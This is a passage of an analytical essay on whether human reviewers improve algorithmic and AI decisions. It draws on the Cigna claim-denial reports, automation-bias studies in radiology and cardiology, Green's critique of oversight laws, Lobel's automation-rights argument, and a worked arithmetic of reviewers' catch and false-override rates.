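Suppose a policy requires customers to report a flood within thirty days, and a customer reports hers on the fortieth because she was in hospital. The system has the dates and the hospital's letter, so no facts are missing. The officer still has to decide whether the deadline should apply to her.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes how judges, police officers, teachers and social workers have to treat everyone equally by following rules while also responding to the person in front of them. Doing more of one means doing less of the other, and no formula gives the right balance.

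Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve what he calls individual justice, the idea that someone should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. A tool that scores claims by their resemblance to past claims can't do this, however accurate it becomes, because it works by generalising from past claims.

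But people generalise too. The officer knows that a stay in hospital is a good excuse because she has known other people who were ill, and it is hard to see how she could judge the case without such experience. A defender of Binns could reply that she can weigh a reason nobody has offered before. That separates her from a scoring formula, but less clearly from a language model that can read the customer's letter and discuss the purpose of the deadline.

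Huq instead objects that lawmakers often choose a fixed rule over a flexible standard to shut out unexpected arguments. A driver who breaks a 50 mph limit can't plead that the road was empty, though he could if the law only required him to drive reasonably. When a rule is meant to exclude new arguments, it doesn't help to have a reviewer who listens to them.

Discretion also harms people, though they are harder to notice than the woman in hospital. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which freed judges to depart from them. Huq reports that differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and that some studies found wider racial disparities. Crootof and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to tailoring, also warn that if it becomes the default, an organisation loses the fairness of treating like cases alike.

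An experiment with a language model illustrates how people can disagree about what good judgement is. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier put to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy influenced the judges but not the model, which followed precedent. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to behave more like the judges and failed, though newer models may behave differently from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. No score can settle whether the model or the judges did better, because that depends on whether judges should apply the law strictly or temper it with sympathy.

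If AI systems do become good at spotting deserving exceptions, the insurer still has to decide whether to let the systems grant them. A system that waives the deadline for every customer with a hospital letter in effect creates a new rule, whereas an officer who waives it once has only made an exception. The new rule may be better, but someone with the authority to change the policy ought to adopt it knowingly.

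### Choices between values

In the New York bail study, a city could use the same program to reduce missed court dates, jail fewer people, or do some of each. A more accurate program would improve all of these options, but the city would still have to choose among them, and the right choice depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have returned to court.

Fairness between groups raises the same kind of choice. Suppose a bail tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants each. If released, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B would miss court. In both groups, the tool flags 60 per cent of those who would miss court, and three-quarters of the people it flags would miss it. The tool therefore flags 400 people in group A, 100 of them wrongly, and 160 people in group B, 40 of them wrongly. Although those two rates are the same in both groups, a defendant who would have attended court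 has a 20 per cent chance of a wrongful flag in group A (100 out of 500) and a 5 per cent chance in group B (40 out of 800).

The designers could equalise those chances only by giving up one of the other two equalities. Huq points out that the common measures can't all be equalised at once, and that handing the decision back to people doesn't help, since their mistakes can be just as uneven and may be more frequent.

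So the claim about values holds however accurate AI becomes, but it doesn't follow that a reviewer should make the choice. If each bail judge decides privately how much a missed court date matters, a defendant's freedom depends on which judge he gets. A legislature, or in the insurer's case its directors, can settle most such trade-offs once and in public. Huq makes the related point that human reasons have already shaped the decision by the time a system runs, because the people who design it choose its goals and data.

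Some decisions are hard to settle in advance. A court deciding whether to take a child from her parents has to weigh her safety against her ties to them. Lawmakers commonly give the court only a broad standard, because they can't say which should matter more for every family. In decisions like this, a person has to weigh values in the particular case, and it matters that the public has given that person the authority to do so.

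In other cases, the values that matter are those of the person affected. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that prediction can't settle choices that change the person who makes them. An AI system may estimate someone's chance of admission to a course or success in a career, but it can't tell them what living that life will mean to them, and a confident prediction may make the future look more settled than it is. The same could apply to a patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one. This is a reason to let the patient choose, and a doctor who reviews the AI's recommendation helps only if she finds out what the patient wants.

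### A hearing by another person

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy the people who judge should also be open to judgement. They do not claim that human judges decide better than AI. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and knows she could one day be the defendant. In their view, this makes the verdict a form of self-rule, which an AI judge could not provide because it could never be put on trial.

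They say this would be a reason to keep some decisions in human hands even if machines produced better results by every measure. A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that the ability to trade places makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that trading places matters because it serves other ends, which AI judges might secure by other means. One such end might be restraint. People who make rules they will never have to live under may be careless or cruel, and knowing that the rules could be applied to them gives them a reason to hold back. This safeguard might be unnecessary for a machine with no interests of its own.

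The argument also depends on how easily the decision-maker and the person affected could trade places. The claims officer probably insures her own home, so a colleague could one day refuse her claim. A well-paid judge is much less likely to ever need housing assistance. The argument therefore works better for juries, which draw on the general public, than for most officials.

Huq doubts that the wish for a human hearing can support a general right to a human decision. European data protection law already contains a version of this right. He thinks mercy is a poor basis for it because nobody is entitled to mercy, but that conclusion does not seem to follow. A prisoner has no right to parole but may have a right to have a board consider it, and a defendant might similarly be entitled to a judge who is capable of mercy.

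Huq's argument about dignity is stronger. Many people who deal with welfare offices and criminal courts meet a stranger who ranks them in a few minutes, airs their failings and may dislike them, rather than the patient listener that defenders of human decisions tend to imagine. They might find an impersonal machine less humiliating. Huq also suspects that the need for human contact is partly habit, and that what feels dehumanising now may seem ordinary to the next generation.

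Giving in to demands for human judgement can lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. It went back to relying on human judgement and found far fewer defective pipes.

According to *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, the law treats a human encounter as essential to the feeling of being heard. A sufficiently attentive chatbot could provide that feeling, so people who insist on a person must think that being heard matters in itself, and that it requires a listener who knows from her own life what it would be like to lose a home.

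Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of examples. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson build their case on the criminal jury. Huq was writing about decisions made in large numbers, with plenty of past data, such as those in welfare, hiring and bail. He left out many of the matters that courts settle by trial, because machines could not plausibly handle them. Someone can consistently want a jury for a murder charge and no reviewer for a routine insurance payment. But Huq based this boundary on what machines could do in 2020, and as machines become able to follow a whole trial, defending the jury will require an argument like Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's.

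Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. This would help a customer whose insurer uses a bad system, but it would not give her anyone to talk to. An officer who approves 200 files a day without speaking to customers doesn't give her that either. In the same eight-hour day, the officer could hold sixteen half-hour conversations with people whose claims the system would refuse.

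## The objection that reviewers become rubber stamps

The claims officer has to look at the file, whether she is there to answer for a refusal or to exercise judgement. Critics who call reviewers rubber stamps often accept that an attentive officer would be worth having, but they doubt that people stay attentive while approving a machine's recommendations all day. They also suspect that some organisations would prefer reviewers not to pay attention.

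### Cigna's doctors and British hiring managers

In the autumn of 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with bone pain, lacked vitamin D. The insurer Cigna, which managed his health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, in a letter signed by one of its doctors, because the test was not "medically necessary". A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that she had refused about 60,000 claims in one month. Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in the same way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

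Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. A program picked out the claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty refusals took about ten seconds. Every month the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how fast they handled these claims. The program was much cruder than a current AI system, so this example is better evidence about reviewers than about AI.

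Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent doctor then read his file and found the test justified, seven months after he had taken it. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a refusal.

Cigna disputes ProPublica's account, calling it biased and incomplete and later disputing its facts as well, according to Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. Cigna says that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody goes without care because the review comes after the treatment. Patients sued in California, where a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let the case continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit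 Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when more time was requested in a filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026), so the court had not yet determined what the doctors did.

Some job applicants in Britain get a review that is nearly as thin. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined employers that use software to score candidates. Its *Meaningful human involvement* (2026) reports frequent signs that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, although most of the employers believed that the managers made the decisions and the software only helped. In one case study, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens, may open some of the ambers, and glances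 at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as decisions by the software alone, which brings extra legal duties.

A manager with hundreds of applications and one vacancy may think it sensible to consider only the candidates the software marks green. But review then catches only one kind of mistake. The manager will probably notice at the interview if the software has marked a weak candidate green, but nobody is likely to find out if it has marked a strong candidate red.

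### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can encourage rubber-stamp reviews. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts about government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Read literally, these restrictions no longer apply once any person takes part, so an agency has a reason to add someone who just signs off on the machine's decisions.

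Another fourteen documents stress that officials keep their discretion. Green replies that officials tend to use it badly, and the studies of bail judges and hiring managers largely support this. Officials can also trust the system too much. London police who were supposed to check matches from a live face-recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were.

The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines this precisely, but together they describe a reviewer who can disagree with the system, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information. Green doubts this would help much. Explanations of how a system reached its answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and people keep relying on automated advice even after being trained and explicitly told to verify it.

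Green also argues that requiring oversight does harm, because it makes people feel safe about systems that agencies should fix or abandon. His best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in the program, but it let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the score is not allowed to change any sentence, judges have no reason to consult it, and if it is allowed to, the court's worries remain.

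Oversight can also shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a face-recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers did investigate badly, but they had not chosen to buy the system, and Green thinks the people who chose it should answer for the arrest.

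These examples show that officials use human review to defend bad systems, but Green has no measurement of how often an agency would have dropped a system if it couldn't have promised a reviewer. He has much more evidence for his claim that review usually fails.

### Why attention fades

Approving a recommendation takes the claims officer one click. To change it, she has to read the file, write down a reason and perhaps defend it to her manager. Some agencies formally require this extra work. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, requires them to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives a tired caseworker a reason to agree with the algorithm.

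The imbalance grows as errors become rarer. Suppose the officer needs ten minutes to check a claim properly. If the system gets ten claims in 200 wrong, she will check an average of twenty files to find each error, which takes a little over three hours. If it gets one in 200 wrong, finding each error takes more than 33 hours. An insurer that rewarded her for each error she found would have to offer ten times as much to make the work equally worthwhile. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports the same argument from the researcher Gérard Cachon, who thinks the cost of getting employees to inspect AI output carefully can become very high as the AI improves.

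In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gives a simple model of this choice. A recruiter can accept the AI's recommendation without effort, or spend effort C to find out for certain whether the candidate is good enough. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. If she thinks the recommendation has probability P of being right, accepting it is worth P and checking it is worth 1 − C, so she checks only when P is less than 1 − C.

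Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and the effort of checking the AI's recommendation takes 0.1 off that. If the AI leaves her 85 per cent sure, she checks and always decides correctly. If a better AI leaves her 95 per cent sure, she doesn't check, because 0.95 is more than the 0.9 she would get by checking, and she is wrong one time in twenty. The better AI has made her decisions worse, even though her choice was reasonable. Her employer is harmed by the mistakes and doesn't benefit from the effort she saves. The problem goes away once the AI is nearly perfect, because there are hardly any mistakes left to miss.

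To test the prediction, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to select candidates purely on mathematical ability, which an international survey had already measured. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one of three systems, which were right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time or almost always, and they knew how accurate theirs was. Recruiters without AI spent 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75 per cent system spent about ten seconds longer, but those with the 85 per cent system spent roughly the same time as those without AI.

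The recruiters spent less time with the better system, but the evidence that they also made worse decisions is weak. They made the right yes-or-no decision 74.4 per cent of the time with the better system and 75.4 per cent with the weaker one, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). When Dell'Acqua also took account of how confident they were, they did better with the weaker system, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that the instructions gave the better system warmer praise as well as a higher score, so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to.

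The model also assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right. Recruiters working without AI were right only 72 per cent of the time, so keeping them attentive would not have been enough.

Even an officer who opens every file sees the AI's recommendation first, and if it is "refuse", she may read the plumber's report looking for reasons to refuse. Psychologists call this anchoring, and human advice can cause it too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, which they were told came from either an AI or a human expert. It harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases. An insurer that replaced its AI with a junior clerk would therefore still have some of the problem.

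### Experiments with wrong recommendations

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

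| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These startling differences probably overstate how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The comparison is with mammograms on which the radiologists had correct advice, and some radiologists would have misread some of those without it. Sánchez notes that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Errors would be rarer in a real clinic, which might make radiologists even less watchful.

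An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a prompt to mean there was nothing to find.

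Experience may protect reviewers from an AI's mistakes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers with false alarms about aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as clear without AI, but only 7 of 30 with the false alarms. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as clear both times. With so few readers, this is a hint at most, and it offers little reassurance to an insurer that hires junior staff to approve claims.

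A reviewer may also need to notice when a system that used to work has broken. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in testing, then made it fail in stages. It classified 90 per cent of the first ten recordings correctly, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also didn't match the recording, which gave participants an extra clue.

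Their average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first ten recordings to 58 per cent in the last. The AI was always wrong by then and there were only two possible answers, so they must still have agreed with it 42 per cent of the time. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, unprompted, that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

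Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Designers call this cognitive forcing, and it is one of the most popular remedies for automation bias, but it didn't help here. On the last ten recordings, this group got 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so they could still hear whether a heart was normal. But they gave up correct answers because the AI disagreed, and their confidence in themselves fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

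Deferring to the AI was reasonable, given what the participants knew. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time, the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right about 86 per cent of the time, so the physician should defer unless something suggests that the AI has changed. The participants had little way to notice such a change, because they never learned which answers were correct. A hospital doctor would have more information, such as the patient's other symptoms, but would also be busier than the participants, who could replay each recording as often as they liked.

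### Lost skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then rely on people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. With less practice, the operators lose skill, yet they must handle the cases the machine couldn't. For example, a claims officer who has approved recommendations for five years may have decided very few claims from scratch.

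Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss among doctors who use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist.

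The fall could have other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming the AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), and Sánchez mentions seasonal changes and differences between the patients. Three months also seems a short time for someone who has done 2,000 procedures to lose a skill. The endoscopists may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as concluding that there was a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", and habits may be easier to restore than skills.

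Even if doctors lose some skill by using AI, patients may still be better off while it is running. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in one randomised trial, but that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned the benefit. The loss of skill matters most if a hospital relies on the same doctors to manage when the AI is down or to notice what it misses.

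### Whether better design would help

The best reply to the objection is that organisations set their reviewers up to fail. Cigna's doctors had no file in front of them and the company measured their speed, so the problem was not lost concentration. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. Processing a refusal individually could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the claims themselves, so Cigna had previously just paid many of them. Signing refusals in bulk made refusing cheaper than paying. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year that it used to pay, and to save $2.4 million.

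Well-designed systems can produce much better results. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard reading, and did 44 per cent less reading. They raised no more false alarms, and cancers found between screenings were no more common. This is far stronger evidence than a laboratory test with 27 or 48 doctors. The trial shows that AI helped the radiologists, but it doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the AI, because it had no group whose scans were read by AI alone.

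Sánchez suggests that such tasks go well because the AI points to a spot on an image that the doctor can check. A diagnosis in fluent prose is harder to check because the doctor has to redo much of the reasoning. That would explain why, in another trial, 50 physicians reasoned no better about difficult cases with GPT-4, now an old model, than without it. The idea is untested, but an insurer could test it cheaply by having its system highlight the policy clause and the photograph behind each refusal.

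Other remedies have a mixed record. Green cites two studies in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their work with an algorithm, so the failure in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule the method out. The claim of 96 per cent accuracy may have undermined those physicians. Making people decide first might also preserve their skills, though each case would take longer. Explanations have done worse. They have raised trust in wrong answers and persuaded people even when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. In one study, people who could see inside a model became worse at detecting its errors.

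Training doesn't eliminate the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned worse than those who received unaltered ones. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

Dratsch told RSNA News that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. That seems plausible, provided they are accountable both for approving wrong AI decisions and for overriding correct ones. An officer whose manager questions only her overrides will feel accountable, but she will approve more of the AI's decisions.

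Some evidence from real offices shows that review can work. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which Allegheny County's child-welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors. So the reply about design is right that failure isn't inevitable, but it is less convincing as a defence of the reviewers that organisations actually employ, because good review is expensive. At ten minutes a file, the insurer would need more than four officers to do what one does now. Employers buy scoring software to save labour, as the ICO observes, and every minute of real review reduces that saving.

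### Institutional oversight

Green wants to replace the general requirement for a human overseer with a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight, which controls whether and how an agency uses a system. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should run by themselves.

In the first stage, the agency has to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses would be off limits, however accurate the system. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how much tests show the algorithm can be trusted. A reliable algorithm could handle most of a decision that needs little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people alone should make it. If the agency wants people to oversee the system, it must show that they can. Green suggests experiments with ordinary volunteers, then with the officials who would use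 the system, and continued monitoring once it is in use.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the algorithm without their approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report on what they want to use and why, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's consent.

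The main advantage of this scheme is that it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the reviewer. A public agency that wanted to copy Cigna's system would have to produce evidence that doctors who sign refusals in batches catch the mistaken ones. The scheme would also reveal failures that no single reviewer can see. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Doctors who saw one alert at a time could not have worked out its error rates, but researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

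Green's scheme has weaknesses too. It covers governments, so it would not apply to Cigna, a private company. A council with forty reports to read may approve them as quickly as the officer approves claims. Developers update AI systems often, so the version in use may soon differ from the one the council approved. Green also says agencies should leave decisions that need discretion to people unless rigorous research shows that an algorithm helps. This favours people, because those who already make such decisions without an algorithm do not have to provide the same proof, and the New York bail study suggests that some of them could not.

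### What a high agreement rate shows

A high rate of agreement with the system does not show that a reviewer is a rubber stamp, because an attentive officer should nearly always agree with a good system. Some official guidance warns that when people agree with an algorithm too often, the decisions may count as automated. But suppose the system gets 199 claims in 200 right. An officer who catches the one mistake agrees with it 99.5 per cent of the time, while a colleague who approves everything unread agrees 100 per cent of the time. Over a day of 200 claims, their decisions differ on only one.

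A lower agreement rate isn't reassuring in itself. Suppose the system decides 190 of 200 claims correctly. An officer who finds and corrects all ten mistakes agrees with it 95 per cent of the time, but so does one who reverses ten decisions at random. On average, the second officer will correct half a mistake and create nine and a half new ones, leaving about 181 correct decisions compared with the first officer's 200.

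Requiring a certain number of overrides would make things worse. If the insurer told its officers to change ten recommendations a day to prove they were thinking, and the system made only one mistake, at least nine customers would get the wrong decision. Similarly, Green argues that if an algorithm is so poor that people need to override it regularly, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

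Two other figures measure a reviewer's performance much better. Her catch rate is the share of the system's errors that she finds and corrects, and her false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes. To measure them, the insurer has to know which recommendations were wrong. It could have someone independent re-examine a random sample of claims, for example, or plant known errors in the queue. It can't rely on complaints, because if patients appealed 5 per cent of 300,000 Cigna refusals, nobody would look again at the other 285,000.

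Records of how reviewers work can at least show when a review is a sham. No one can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, and Cigna's doctors didn't have the files open. Those facts would show that the reviews were a sham no matter what share of the refusals the doctors had signed. Longer times are weaker evidence of a real review, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it.

Disagreeing with an AI is not necessarily a sign of good review. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters given a system that was 85 per cent accurate followed its advice only about three-quarters of the time, and got 74 per cent of their decisions right. As Collins points out, they would have done better to accept every recommendation.

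## The case for removing the reviewer when the AI is more accurate

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks there should be laws for cases where a machine does better than the people who can overrule it, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment. In *Automation Rights* (2024), she argues that people should have a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans, that organisations should sometimes have a duty to use it, and that the law should "prohibit human intervention" in certain circumstances.

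Lobel complains that lawmakers ask how often AI fails but not how often people fail at the same task. She wants them to compare the two on accuracy, but also on how many people each can serve, how well others can follow its reasoning and trace its mistakes, and how fast it improves. The claims officer may do worse than the AI on some of these other measures too. She can't say exactly why she doubted one customer and believed another, and an insurer that finds a flaw in her reasoning can't correct it in all its other officers overnight.

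One of Lobel's precedents comes from aviation. Airliners may fly with just a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. The rule gives the autopilot's steering priority over the pilots' when planes are this close, though the pilots are still on the loop because they can take over. Lobel also supports the California governor's 2023 and 2024 vetoes of bills that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. She thinks a trucker's override could make the road more dangerous.

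Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau feared a similar outcome in medicine. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), they predicted that once a diagnostic system was demonstrably better than doctors, US malpractice law would require hospitals to use it. A doctor who overrode it would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk", so doctors would tend to defer, and hospitals would come under pressure to leave diagnosis to the machine. They want the law to require a doctor's meaningful participation instead, though they accept that this would be expensive. Berz disputes their prediction in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, arguing that a better average score creates no duty to rely on a system unless the doctor's institution has endorsed it and the doctor knows enough about it to make an informed judgement.

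Nicholson Price, who wrote *Humans in the Loop* with Crootof and Kaminski, takes a milder position than Lobel. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price thinks oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians to check each recommendation.

### The arithmetic of review

Whether the officer makes decisions more accurate depends on three numbers. Call the system's error rate *e*, her catch rate *c* and her false override rate *f*. After she has reviewed the claims, the remaining mistakes are the system's errors that she missed and the correct decisions that she spoiled:

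error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means she has to correct more decisions than she spoils.

Suppose she catches half of the system's errors and wrongly changes 2 per cent of its correct decisions. On a day of 200 claims, the averages are:

| System's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors she corrects | Correct decisions she spoils | Wrong after review |
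|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 3.6 | 13.6 (6.8%) |
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 3.8 | 8.8 (4.4%) |
| 3.8% | 7.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.7 (3.8%) |
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 (2.5%) |

The officer's skill is the same in every row. She prevents about a third of the mistakes when she reviews the worst system, but causes four-fifths of the final mistakes when she reviews the best. Her review breaks even when the system's error rate is *f*/(*c* + *f*), which for her is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8 per cent.

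*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves an equivalent condition for yes-or-no decisions. A person who changes the outcome only when she disagrees with the machine improves on it only if more than half of her overrides are right. The officer's overrides are right 74 per cent of the time when the system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, but only 20 per cent of the time when it is wrong in 1 per cent. At that lower error rate, she would be worth having on accuracy alone only if she made no more than one wrong override a day.

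The condition doesn't depend on how accurate the officer would be by herself. An AI's win over people in a head-to-head test therefore doesn't prove that they should stop reviewing its decisions. A porter who knows nothing about sociology can improve on Meehl's equation if he corrects it only when he has seen a plaster cast on the professor's leg. An expert who often beats the equation can still make its predictions worse by overruling it too often. The insurer could also send the officer only the claims on which the system has low confidence, where its error rate is higher.

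### Mistakes that cost different amounts

The formula treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose the officer reviews only the claims that the system wants to refuse. The system's errors are then valid claims refused, and her wrong overrides are invalid claims paid. If the system is wrong about 1 per cent of its refusals, she pays about four invalid claims for each valid one she restores. Review is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal is at least four times as bad as a wrong payment. If the system is wrong about 0.1 per cent of its refusals, a wrong refusal would have to be forty times as bad.

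Suppose a wrong payment costs $10,000 and a wrong refusal does $50,000 of harm to a family, including the winter they spend elsewhere. At an error rate of 1 per cent, review prevents an average of $250 of harm per refusal and causes $198, a net gain of $52. If a wrong refusal does only $40,000 of harm, the gain falls to $2, which is less than the $2.40 that 2.4 minutes of the officer's time would cost at $60 an hour.

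The insurer has a reason to calculate this differently, because it pays the officer's wages and any claims approved by mistake, while the family bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal. If the insurer counts only its own costs, it will remove the officer when its customers would still be better off with her reviewing claims.

Preventing a rare disaster can justify keeping a reviewer who makes decisions less accurate on average. Suppose a hospital's system handles 10,000 prescriptions and gets 100 of them wrong. Of those mistakes, 99 are minor, such as a tablet for a patient who would prefer a liquid, and one is a fatal overdose. A pharmacist with the officer's catch rate and false override rate corrects 50 of the 100 but wrongly changes 198 of the 9,900 correct prescriptions, so mistakes rise from 100 to 248. But on average she prevents one death in every 20,000 prescriptions while adding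 about 300 minor mistakes, and most patients would surely accept that.

This works only if the reviewer's own mistakes stay minor. If one in 396 of her wrong changes killed a patient, she would cause as many deaths as she prevented. She also has to recognise the overdose, so a hospital that justifies having a reviewer by pointing to a possible disaster should plant errors of that kind and test whether she spots them.

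### Errors that the reviewer shares

The officer's catch rate will probably fall below 50 per cent as the system improves, because her attention is likely to fade as errors become rarer and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Suppose the original twenty errors include ten obvious ones, of which she catches nine, and ten subtle ones, of which she catches one. A new version makes no obvious errors and only two subtle ones. Her catch rate falls from 50 to 10 per cent, although she is as careful as before. The error rate is now 2.9 per cent with her review and 1 per cent without it, and her break-even point has risen from 3.8 to 16.7 per cent.

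The officer cannot see some errors because she and the system have learned from the same sources. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a human judgement may add little independent information to a machine's because both may rest on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. If the insurer's manual misreads an exclusion for floods, a system trained on past decisions and an officer trained on the manual will refuse the same valid claims, even if she reads each file twice.

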